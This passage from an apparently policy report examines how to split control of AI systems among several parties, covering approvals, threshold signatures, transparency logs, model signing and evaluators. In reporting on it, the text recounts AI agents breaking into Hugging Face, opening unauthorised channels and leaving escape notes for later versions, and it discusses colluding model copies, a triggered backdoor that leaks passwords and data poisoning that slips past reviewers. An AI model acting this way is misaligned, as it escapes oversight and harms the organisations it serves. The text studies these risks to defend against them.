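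In an emergency, needing a second person's approval can slow the response, even if the approver is attentive. Many organisations therefore have a "break-glass" procedure, which lets one person act alone but immediately alerts others and requires a review afterwards. This works well for actions that others can undo, such as restoring an old system prompt, but not for irreversible ones, such as copying weights.

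### Executives who control the approvers

An executive can put pressure on the approvers, replace them, or order an engineer to change the approval software. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior leaders often have the authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence internal reviews. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as examples of concentrated power without accountability. They are concerned that an executive could give a highly capable model a secret loyalty, a risk also raised in Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups.

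The software can close the simplest loophole by treating a change to its own rules as a sensitive action. If copying weights requires two approvals, removing that requirement should also take at least two, including one from outside the department that wants the change. The same should apply to adding or removing approvers, since an executive could otherwise appoint two loyal approvers before filing a request.

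These measures slow an abuse down and mean that more people witness it. They do not stop an executive who can dismiss every approver and appoint replacements through the correct procedure. The company could require one approval to come from someone its management cannot remove, such as a board representative or an outside organisation. It could also tell the board about every replacement and make new approvers wait two weeks before their approvals count, so that someone has time to object.

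Rules written in a policy have the same weakness. According to Blockport, senior officials including the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel can propose changes to OpenAI's governance framework. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers' commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Without a published list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had made a sensible correction or backed away from a commitment.

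There is a reasonable case for letting executives overrule some refusals, since they are legally responsible for the company and an approver can be wrong, obstructive or compromised. A company could let the chief executive overrule a refusal to launch a product, but not a refusal to allow secret access to weights or changes to the logs. Others can see a launch and respond if the decision was bad, but a secret change to a model may stay hidden until it has caused harm.

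### AI agents as requesters and approvers

AI agents now do much of the work that generates requests. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to writing internal AI code rose a hundredfold in six months. An agent often works with the permissions of the employee who started it. If that employee can approve the agent's request, the log shows two names but only one person has made a decision. A two-person rule should therefore count an agent and whoever controls it as one party.

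Companies may also want AI systems to approve requests, because software can read every line of a change and does not get bored. The main problem is independence. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10 per cent of harmful requests. The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how often it misses the same ones:

| Second reviewer | Chance that it misses what the first one missed | Harmful requests that pass both |
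|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 10% | 1% |
| A different developer's model | 40% | 4% |
| A copy of the same model | 90% | 9% |

The percentages are invented, but the reasoning applies to any number of copies. A request worded to deceive one copy will probably deceive the others. If an insider has given the model a secret loyalty, every copy has it, so the agent requesting an action and the agent approving it may collude without exchanging a message.

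Agents have also communicated in ways their developers did not intend. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had set up unauthorised communication channels, according to CIOL. Transformer cites a Reuters report that another internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, about how agents could escape the company's restrictions. An approval rule that counted each copy of such a model as a separate key holder would be unsafe.

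Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers, so that employees can use one to check another's work. The same idea could help an AI company, but the company would have to show its confidential code to a competitor's model. Different models also learn from much of the same public text, so an attacker who poisons that text might affect several of them.

Even a separate, honest reviewer can miss an attack. Banerjee and Aarne describe research on a method called Phantom Transfer, in which the researchers used a language model to check training data for poisoned samples. They told the model exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it would produce, but it still failed to filter out the poisoned samples. Such a reviewer should not be the only check on a dataset change.

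An AI reviewer is safer if it can refuse a request or send it to a person but cannot give the required approval. Under this rule, a reviewer that is a copy of the requesting model would add little protection, but it could not replace a human approver. Mistaken refusals would delay work, and people might read requests less carefully if they assumed the AI reviewer had found every problem. The company could check for this by planting harmful requests, having the AI reviewer let them through, and counting how many the human approvers catch.

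## Recording who approved what

Requiring several approvals makes abuse harder, but it can also make responsibility harder to assign. Suppose three of the five parties from the earlier examples approve the release of a model that then causes harm. Each of the five can deny signing and claim that three of the others did. Whether anyone can identify the three signers depends on the kind of signature they used and on who kept the record.

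### Signatures that identify the signers

A FROST signature looks the same whichever holders produced it. The coordinator can record who took part, but its records are weak evidence, because any group large enough to sign can also work out everyone else's share. In the earlier two-of-three example, holders 1 and 2 have the shares 8 and 11. The points (1, 8) and (2, 11) fix the line 5 + 3x, so the two holders can together calculate holder 3's share, 14, and sign as if holder 3 had taken part.

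The simplest remedy is to replace the joint key with a separate key for each party and have the servers accept a release only if it has three valid signatures. This multisignature identifies everyone who signed, and no group can frame another. Boneh and Komlo note in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (2022) that Bitcoin users commonly protect funds this way. They give the example of a bank that needs three of five executives to authorise a transfer. If the transfer turns out to be fraudulent, the signature identifies the three who approved it.

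Naming the signers in public has disadvantages. It tells an attacker whose keys are worth stealing, and it could expose a small foundation to pressure over an unpopular decision. Boneh and Komlo therefore designed a signature that hides the signers from the public but lets a designated "tracer" identify them:

1. The signers send their contributions to a coordinator, which combines them.
2. The coordinator encrypts part of the combined signature so that only the tracer can read it. It also encrypts a mark for each holder, 1 for those who signed and 0 for the rest.
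3. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof that enough holders signed and that the marks are correct.
4. Anyone can check the proof. Only the tracer can decrypt the marks.

The table compares the three kinds of signature under a three-of-five rule. The sizes follow from Boneh and Komlo's formulas, assuming 32 bytes for each number or curve point.

| Signature | Who can identify the signers | Signature size | Public key size |
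|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold signature | Nobody, from the signature alone | 64 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Three separate signatures | Everyone | 192 bytes | 160 bytes |
| Private signature with a tracer | The tracer | About 770 bytes | About 450 bytes |

With five holders, even the largest of these is tiny, so size is not a good reason to choose one over another. Separate signatures are the best default for approving an AI system's release, unless the signers have a good reason to stay anonymous.

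A tracer can abuse its position by identifying signers without cause. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* (2024) criticises the original design for leaving the tracer unrestrained, and proposes that witnesses take part. Boneh and Komlo mention that several parties could share the tracing key. If the same five organisations shared it under a three-of-five rule, the three that approved a harmful release could refuse to help trace it, and the other two could not trace it alone. A two-of-five rule would avoid this, but would also let any two organisations identify the signers.

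Tracing shows which keys signed an approval, but not who used them or why. An organisation whose key appears on a harmful approval may say that somebody stole it. Boneh and Komlo treat detecting such theft as a use of their method, since tracing a forged signature would show which machines an attacker had broken into. The excuse is less convincing if the organisation had to report thefts promptly and did not.

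### Finding the party that cheated

A cryptographic protocol has "identifiable abort" if the honest parties can tell who made it fail, for example by sending a wrong value.

FROST allows this check because each secret number has a public counterpart, the number multiplied by the base point B. Suppose holder 1 has the share 8 and the multiplier 2, its one-time numbers combine to 4, and the hash c is 3. It should send 4 + 3 × 2 × 8 = 52, which is 1 modulo 17. The others know the points 4B and 8B, so they can calculate 4B + 6 × 8B, which equals B. If holder 1 sends 2 instead, they see that 2B does not equal B. If every holder also signs its messages with its own key, the wrong value becomes evidence that an outsider can check.

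The tags that protect multi-party computation are less informative. A failed check shows that somebody altered a value, but the parties check the total, so they need further proofs to find out who did it.

It is harder to tell who is responsible when a contribution is missing. If the regulator's contribution never arrives, the regulator may have withheld it, or the coordinator may have discarded it. The parties can rule out the coordinator by posting their messages, before a deadline, in a place they can all read. Everyone then knows whose message is missing, but not whether that party refused or its server failed. A holder that objects to a release should therefore sign its refusal and give reasons, so that the record includes objections as well as approvals.

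### How a transparency log works

A signed approval is of little use to outsiders if the developer holds the only copy and can delete it. A transparency log is a public record whose operator can add entries but cannot alter or remove them without being noticed.

Most such logs use a hash tree. The operator hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single "root" hash remains. Changing any entry changes this root. WhatsApp uses a hash tree with 32-byte hashes for its record of users' public keys.

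**Proving that an entry is there.** Suppose the evaluator wants to confirm that entry 3 is in a log of eight entries. The operator supplies the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The evaluator hashes entry 3, combines the result with these three hashes in order, and should get the published root. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

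**Proving that no entry was altered or removed.** Suppose the evaluator saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The operator supplies the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. Hashing the old root with this combined hash should give the new root. If the operator had altered or removed one of the first four entries, the result would not match.

These proofs do not stop an operator from keeping two logs, one for the regulator and one for everybody else, because each log would be consistent with its own past. Independent witnesses address this by checking, before they sign a new root, that it extends the last root they signed. Users accept only roots with enough witness signatures.

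If users accept signatures from any two of three witnesses, one dishonest witness can support two conflicting logs by signing one with each of the two honest witnesses. If users require all three signatures, all three witnesses would have to be dishonest, but a single absent witness would stop new entries from taking effect.

### Certificate transparency

The web already depends on logs like these. When a browser connects to a website, it checks a certificate in which a certification authority vouches that the site's key belongs to the site's owner. Any authority that a browser trusts can issue a certificate for any site, so one careless or compromised authority endangers everyone. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates.

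Engineers responded with certificate transparency, in which several independent organisations run public logs of certificates. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have received it. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

One case shows both the system's value and its main weakness. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that helps devices find websites. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), an authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said it had made them for internal tests and entered the address by mistake. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

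The first certificate appeared in the logs about 18 months before anyone reported a problem. On 1 September 2025 somebody posted about the certificates on the forum Hacker News. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two private reports over the next two days, and began to investigate only after *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) described the certificates on a public mailing list. Fina had revoked all of them by the next morning.

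Cloudflare runs a certificate log and alerts its customers to wrongly issued certificates, yet it missed the entries for three reasons. Its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses. It received too many notices for its staff to check by hand and had not built adequate filters. Because there were so many notices, it had never switched on alerts for some of its own domains.

Luck also played a part, because most programs that use the 1.1.1.1 service do not require certificates to be logged, and Fina could have left these out. A log is a complete record only of actions that some machine blocks unless they are logged.

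### Signed models and logged prompts

AI companies have begun to use the same tools. The most widespread is model signing, which lets users check that a downloaded model is the one its publisher released. In April 2025, Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a free signing library, developed with Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the accompanying format.

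The publisher lists a hash of every file in the model, including the weights and settings, and signs the list. A user hashes the downloaded files and checks the signature against the publisher's public certificate. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. OpenSSF has worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them.

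Apple and Meta log the software that answers users' requests. Outside researchers can already check Apple's log of Private Cloud Compute releases. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the software it runs in Google's data centres too, though it planned to phase in the full protections over the summer of 2026.

Meta's log covers more parts of the AI system. Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp in enclaves, sends hashes of its programs, models and system prompts to a log that Cloudflare maintains. The enclaves load a model or prompt only if they have proof that it is in the log, and users' phones check the proofs before sending any messages. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026) describes the same check in WhatsApp's private AI chat.

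| Who | What the record covers | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, since March 2025 | Files of its own models in NGC | The downloaded files |
| Apple, since 2024 | Private Cloud Compute software | The published programs |
| Meta, since 2025 | Programs, models, system prompts and approved processors | Programs and processor identities, but not models or prompts |

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, revised October 2026) acknowledges in a footnote that Cloudflare's record is a simple list, not a hash tree. Outsiders can download it, but they can't use the short proofs described above to confirm that nothing is missing, so they would have to compare it with copies they had saved. WhatsApp's record of users' keys is better protected because it uses a hash tree and Cloudflare audits it from outside.

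Meta paid two security companies to review the system before its launch. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, found three flaws that would have kept researchers from listing all the software that handled users' data. Meta fixed them. Hess and colleagues also noted that the log relies on one central party being honest. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, similarly noted that users must trust Cloudflare not to collude with Meta, even though Cloudflare's contract is with Meta. Cloudflare is ultimately restrained by the damage its reputation would suffer if anyone found out.

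None of these records identifies the people or organisations that approved an entry. Nvidia's signature shows that Nvidia published a model, not that a safety team agreed to it. Companies could add this information without new cryptography by including each approver's signature in the entry.

### A secret prompt edit

Suppose an employee of the developer, acting alone, can change a chatbot's live system prompt. The servers load only prompts whose hashes are in a public log, and users' apps use attestation to check this. Company policy requires a second person to sign each log entry, but the servers do not enforce this. The evaluator's software checks for missing signatures once an hour.

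1. At 3 a.m. on Monday, the employee adds a sentence that tells the chatbot to ignore criticism of the company's owner, and submits the new prompt's hash to the log.
2. The log operator records the hash and the time. The servers load the prompt, and the apps accept it.
3. At 4 a.m., the evaluator's software finds an entry without a second signature and alerts its staff. They know that the prompt has changed and when, but they can't work out the text from the hash.
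4. The evaluator asks for the text, which the developer has agreed to supply within 24 hours. It hashes what it receives. If the developer sent a harmless substitute, the hash would not match.
5. By 4 a.m. on Tuesday at the latest, the evaluator has read the added sentence, or can announce that the developer refused to show it.

Users may have received slanted answers for 25 hours. If the servers had enforced the second signature, as in multi-party authorisation, they would have rejected the prompt at 3 a.m. The log only detects the edit, but it does so even if the developer's management ordered the change, as long as users' apps require a logged prompt.

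Before hashing the prompt, the developer should add a long random number to it and give that number to the evaluator with the text. Otherwise, anyone who knew the old prompt could guess the new sentence and test each guess against the public hash.

Small changes to the arrangement make a large difference to who finds out:

| Arrangement | What a reader of the log finds | Who notices the edit |
|---|---|---|
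| The evaluator checks every hour | A new prompt without a second signature | The evaluator, within an hour |
| The employee skips the log | Nothing | Users, at once, because their apps refuse to connect |
| Entries have no approvals, as in Meta's log | A new prompt that looks like a routine update | Perhaps a colleague who knows that no update was due |
| Nobody reads the log | A new prompt without a second signature | Perhaps users, once the answers seem odd |

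Even in the last case, an investigator can later use the log to establish exactly when the prompt changed, and the company cannot secretly alter the recorded date.

Withdrawing a bad prompt also takes time. Meta publishes a list of withdrawn items every three hours, but each signed list is valid for 24 hours, so a dishonest operator could keep presenting an old list for up to a day. Old prompts and programs need an expiry date for the same reason. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that an attacker could have kept using an outdated, vulnerable version of Meta's software indefinitely, because phones did not check the age of its log entry. Meta corrected this as well.

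An insider might also change something the model reads other than the system prompt, and a log of prompts alone would miss that change. Meta's log has separate categories for a list of trending topics and for the thresholds of its integrity checks, either of which could affect answers.

### What a hash leaves out

A hash identifies a file exactly but gives no information about what the file does. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. When the trigger appeared while the altered model was running as a coding assistant, the model leaked a project's passwords. A user who compared the model's hash with the original's would have noticed the change. But if someone at Alibaba had inserted the backdoor before release, the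 hash and signature would both have been correct.

In guidance covered by the same article, Microsoft and Nvidia recommend checking a model's origin before testing its behaviour. They advise companies to record any unsigned model as an open risk. This order makes sense because test results are useful only if the tested model is the one that later runs. A log can show that the two are the same if the evaluator signs its test report together with the model's hash.

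Programs are easier to examine than weights, but a hash alone is not enough to show what a program does. Hess and colleagues found that outsiders could not rebuild Meta's software from public source code. Researchers can confirm that a downloaded program matches the one in the log, but they have to study it in machine-readable form to find out what it does. Meta can also delay releasing a program, typically by up to 90 days, if it contains a security fix that a supplier wants to keep secret temporarily. Hess and colleagues recommend that Meta commit to a maximum delay and, where it must wait longer, pay an independent reviewer to examine the changes and publish the result.

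Some entries will never be public, because developers treat weights and many prompts as trade secrets and because an approval may describe a dangerous capability. South distinguishes having an audit trail from being able to verify that it is accurate and complete. The public can verify that a confidential entry exists and has not changed, but only a trusted reader can judge its contents.

Bakos Lang and colleagues acted as such readers for Meta. They read the prompts that Private Processing used to summarise messages and judged them suitable. Their review took 115 person-days in the first half of 2025 and doesn't cover any prompt that Meta has added since. A standing reader would need access to every new entry, the right to publish an objection, and enough independence from the developer to use that right.

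## Choosing the key holders

Someone who reads confidential log entries on the public's behalf can object to a dangerous release only if the developer cannot silence or dismiss them. The same is true of every organisation that holds a key share, signs chip licences or runs part of a model. The calculations for the three-of-five rule were mostly based on the assumption that the five holders fail independently. But real organisations often share software, governments and sources of money, any of which can make them fail together.

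### What the holders have in common

If each of five holders has a 10 per cent chance of losing its share to an intruder, the intruder has a 0.86 per cent chance of collecting three shares. Suppose a single event, such as a flaw in a program that all five use, also has a 2 per cent chance of exposing every share. The total risk is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.9914, or about 2.8 per cent, and most of it comes from the shared flaw. As with forged attestations, adding holders barely helps. With nine holders and a threshold of five, separate break-ins would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding, but the total risk would still be 2.1 per cent.

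| Common cause | How it affects several holders | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared software | One flaw exposes every copy | Programs by different authors |
| One cloud company | Its staff or an outage can affect every share stored there | Separate providers, or the holders' own machines |
| One government | It can order every holder on its territory to hand over a share | Holders in several countries |
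| One funder | Holders that need its money avoid displeasing it | Separate or pooled funding |

A common cause can do as much damage without affecting all five holders. Suppose the evaluator gets all its money from the foundation and would hand over its share if the foundation asked. Whoever controls the foundation then has two shares and needs only one more. The table is based on a 10 per cent chance that an intruder will take control of each independent holder, and the same chance for each group with one controller.

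| Ties among the five holders | Chance that an intruder gets three shares |
|---|---|
| None | 0.86% |
| Two have the same controller | 2.8% |
| Three have the same controller | 10% |

In the last case, the five holders protect the key no better than a single holder would.

Nobody can measure these probabilities for real organisations, but the holders can list what they share. Under a three-of-five rule, no single program, cloud company, government or funder should affect three holders, because any three can open the file and losing any three locks everyone out. The five organisations in the earlier example would fail this test if they were all American, even if they did different work.

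### Why one company cannot act as several

Dauterman and colleagues explain that a company can create separate domains only by giving up control of some servers and persuading other organisations to run them. Renting machines from several clouds is not enough, because the company still holds all the passwords.

They surveyed existing systems and found several that had managed this. Prio, a system for collecting statistics without seeing any individual's data, splits each user's data between two servers. When Firefox uses Prio, the browser's maker, Mozilla, runs one server and the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a public-benefit corporation, runs the other. For statistics on Covid-19 exposure alerts, ISRG shared the task with the US National Institutes of Health. Another system hides people's browsing from the companies that look up website addresses for them. One organisation sees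 only who is asking, and another sees only the address they want.

These arrangements took a lot of work. ISRG found that even debugging was hard when the two organisations had different procedures for releasing software. Meta built a system for measuring a campaign's results jointly with the advertiser, and at first bringing in each new advertiser took months.

Other systems were easier to set up but less independent. Some blockchains have many nominal participants who rent their machines from the same specialist company, so a break-in at that company could compromise a large part of the network. The cryptocurrency custody firms mentioned earlier are also in this group.

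Dauterman and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no negotiation between organisations. It combines enclaves with a public log:

1. The developer publishes its program and records the program's hash in the log.
2. It sets up servers in several domains, preferably with enclaves from different manufacturers.
3. Each enclave runs a small, fixed program that loads the developer's program in a sandbox, an isolated area from which it cannot interfere with anything else.
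4. When the developer sends an update, the fixed program tells users the new hash before running it.
5. Users compare this hash with the log. If the two differ, the attestation gives them proof that they can show to anyone.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. Producing one holder's part of a threshold signature took 10.2 milliseconds on an ordinary server, 14.9 in the sandbox and 15.8 in the sandbox inside an enclave, which is 55 per cent longer than on the ordinary server. Looking something up in an existing certificate log took another 35 milliseconds on average. These delays are too short to notice when approving a model's release.

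The remedy suits a company that wants to protect its users from intruders. It protects them much less from the company itself, which still writes every update and could hide a backdoor in published code. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that some domains may have to share a type of hardware because few companies make enclaves. For shared control of an AI system, the larger problem is that all five enclaves only run the developer's code. Users can find out which program is running, but no other organisation can refuse a request.

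### The key that signs the internet's root

The internet has relied on outside key holders since 2010. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and a chain of digital signatures, starting from a single root key, lets computers check the answers. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps copies of this key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in Virginia and California.

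About four times a year, ICANN holds a ceremony at one of the sites to sign the working keys for the next three months. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, known as crypto officers, who do not work for ICANN. Each officer has the key to a deposit box containing a smartcard, and the device works only with cards from at least three officers. A separate group of seven people holds shares for recovering the root key after a disaster, and recovery requires five of them. The ceremony follows a published script, and anyone can watch it online.

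With the same 10 per cent figures as before, a three-of-seven rule has only a 0.02 per cent chance of lock-out but a 2.6 per cent chance of theft, three times that of a three-of-five rule. The low threshold is reasonable because a thief would also have to get past the guards, safes and cameras.

The arrangement has survived some disruptions. In February 2020, a faulty lock on a safe delayed a ceremony by several days. Two months later, the pandemic prevented officers from travelling, so several sent their box keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video. ICANN signed enough material for nine months instead of three. The officers thus chose to give up some of their control, temporarily and in public.

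ICANN's key ceremony is an imperfect precedent for AI. The officers only check that ICANN follows the script, while people holding keys to an AI system might have to judge whether a new model is safe. Both ceremony sites are in the United States, so one government could seize both. ICANN also controls the buildings and could drill open the safe deposit boxes. The ceremony is a better precedent for opening an archived model a few times a year than for a service that restarts machines every day.

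### Candidates for an AI system

Regulators have legal authority, but they may be unable to judge what they are approving. Chatham House, a British policy institute, says that most lack the computing power and technical staff to test leading models themselves, and depend on what developers report or voluntarily let them see. It gives the example of Britain's AI Safety Institute, which received £100 million for its first two years, less than large AI companies spend in a week. Holding a key share costs almost nothing, but deciding when to use it can be expensive, and a regulator that cannot afford to investigate will probably approve whatever the developer sends.

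A government may also influence several holders at once. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that the US government will take increasing control of advanced AI for security reasons. He says developers already involve the administration in sensitive decisions, though no law requires it. He recommends dividing control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside organisations. For example, a regulator's approval could require a second signature from an office that answers to the legislature. This would help against one overreaching agency, but less against an emergency law that binds both the regulator and the office.

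A foundation's independence depends on where its money comes from. If it has invested heavily in AI companies, refusing a request could reduce its own wealth. It would also have to hire or borrow experts to assess requests.

Rival developers have the expertise and would be hard to deceive about a training run. But a rival profits from delaying a competitor, and two rivals might agree to approve each other's requests without looking closely. Developers also fear losing trade secrets to one another. A rival could still hold a share of the key to an archived model, because it can agree to open the archive without seeing the contents.

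Independent evaluators have the most relevant experience, and their recent agreements with two leading developers give some idea of how independent they would be as key holders.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the accord includes a voluntary pledge by the companies to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices.

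Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from a group of evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

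Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Anthropic is also discussing trials with METR, a non-profit evaluator that would use its own money. If every developer paid a fixed levy and a separate body chose the evaluators, an evaluator would not lose income by reporting unfavorable results. Government funding would also remove the dependence on developers, but the government would then fund both the evaluator and the regulator.

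OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table draws on Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), ITPro and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which employees the team may speak to |
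| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | One training run, a narrower task than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Examine the internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an outside team. According to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the four organisations are good choices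 and the work is valuable, but notes that none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

Employees may also hesitate to speak openly. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

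Companies have also tried to control what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve whole reports but would remove confidential information.

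The companies' concern is reasonable, because an evaluator who moves between developers could pass secrets to a competitor. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

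The published terms don't let an evaluator stop a training run or block a release. Anthropic says it remains responsible for its models' safety and will keep training and releasing them while the evaluators work. The evaluators are therefore observers, and would become key holders only if the company's servers required their signature to load a model.

There is also a case against giving evaluators a veto now. Alex Mallen, of the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is difficult to conclude from tests how a model will behave in other settings. Evaluators have also had little time to investigate. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at the company. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.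 An evaluator with a veto would face the same shortage of time and evidence, and could block a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

### Nine states and one model

A more ambitious proposal gives the shares to governments. The philosopher William MacAskill describes it in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He wants several democracies to develop it together so that no single country controls it. He presents the note as unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong.

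The project would have nine founding members. Five are the countries of the "Five Eyes" intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to making advanced chips. The founders would build data centres with kill switches that the leaders of all nine could use. "If technically feasible", each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

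Two-thirds of nine is six, so any six founders can decrypt the weights and any four can block decryption.

| Founders acting together | Can they decrypt? | Can they block? |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | No | No |
| The four chip-producing countries | No | Yes |
| The Five Eyes | No, they need one more | Yes |
| Any six without the United States | Yes | Yes |

The Five Eyes' close cooperation makes the threshold easier to reach than it looks. If the other four usually followed the American position, the United States would need only one more founder. The four chip-producing countries could still stop it only if they all refused.

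Each member's votes depend on its ownership share. The United States owns 52 per cent, and the other eight founders own 15 per cent in total. Countries outside the project that agree to its limits on training share 10 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent is for sale to other countries and to companies, but companies get no votes. Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as releasing or deploying a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

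Whether the United States can reach two-thirds of the votes alone depends on who buys the remaining equity, and on whether non-voting shares count towards the total:

| Who votes | Votes in total | American share |
|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all 23 points | 100 | 52% |
| Companies buy all 23 points, which are left out of the count | 77 | 67.5% |
| As in the previous row, and countries outside the project cannot vote | 67 | 77.6% |

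In the middle case, the United States would fall below two-thirds if countries bought more than one of the 23 points. The requirement that six founders consent is therefore the more reliable limit on American power. But MacAskill's draft treaty, printed as an appendix to the note, omits this requirement and requires only two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought all the available equity and it was excluded from the vote count, the United States could deploy a model, publish its weights or amend the treaty without any other country's consent. The draft also omits the kill switches and the split weights. These omissions are probably oversights in an unfinished text, but they would remove most of the plan's protection against its strongest member.

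The two rules can also conflict. No proposal can pass without American votes, because everyone else together has at most 48 per cent. Yet six other founders have enough shares to decrypt the weights. If they had the encrypted file and enough chips, they could run a model that the project had voted not to deploy. The founders could prevent this by requiring an American share for every decryption, as in the earlier arrangement that gave the developer a veto, but the United States could then stop everyone else from decrypting the weights.

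### Half the data centres in one country

The plan places half of the project's data centres in the United States. MacAskill proposes the kill switches and the split weights partly to guard against the US government taking full control of those data centres once AGI exists.

The split key would protect any model the founders had not yet decrypted, but not one already running in an American data centre. Enclaves would give only limited protection there, because a government that controlled the building could keep the machines running while its specialists attacked the hardware.

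Soldiers inside the building could block the kill switch's signal, a weakness that chip licences avoid. The plan also leaves unclear whether each leader could use the switch alone. If each of the nine could, and each had a 1 per cent chance of using it wrongly in a given year, the chance of a wrongful shutdown that year would be 8.6 per cent.

The eight other founders' strongest protection may be physical. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and these founders have enough shares to keep using the model there. Some of them also supply equipment that American chip production needs, and MacAskill lists threatening to withhold it as one way they could bring the United States into the project. The keys would still prevent a sudden, secret takeover of a stored model.

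States seem unlikely to agree to any of this. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to restrict its AI industry through treaties, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training. MacAskill expects governments to change their minds if they come to believe AGI is close, because those left out would fear losing all influence.

### Deadlock and emergencies

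MacAskill took his model from Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat dealt with deadlock. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but 14 kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 per cent from other members, which meant at least some European votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

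The five key holders of an AI system could copy this rule by normally requiring four signatures for a release, but accepting three after a public wait of 14 days. With the earlier figures, absences would delay 8.1 per cent of releases, but only 0.9 per cent would remain blocked after the wait. Three colluding holders could force a release through, but everyone else would have two weeks' warning.

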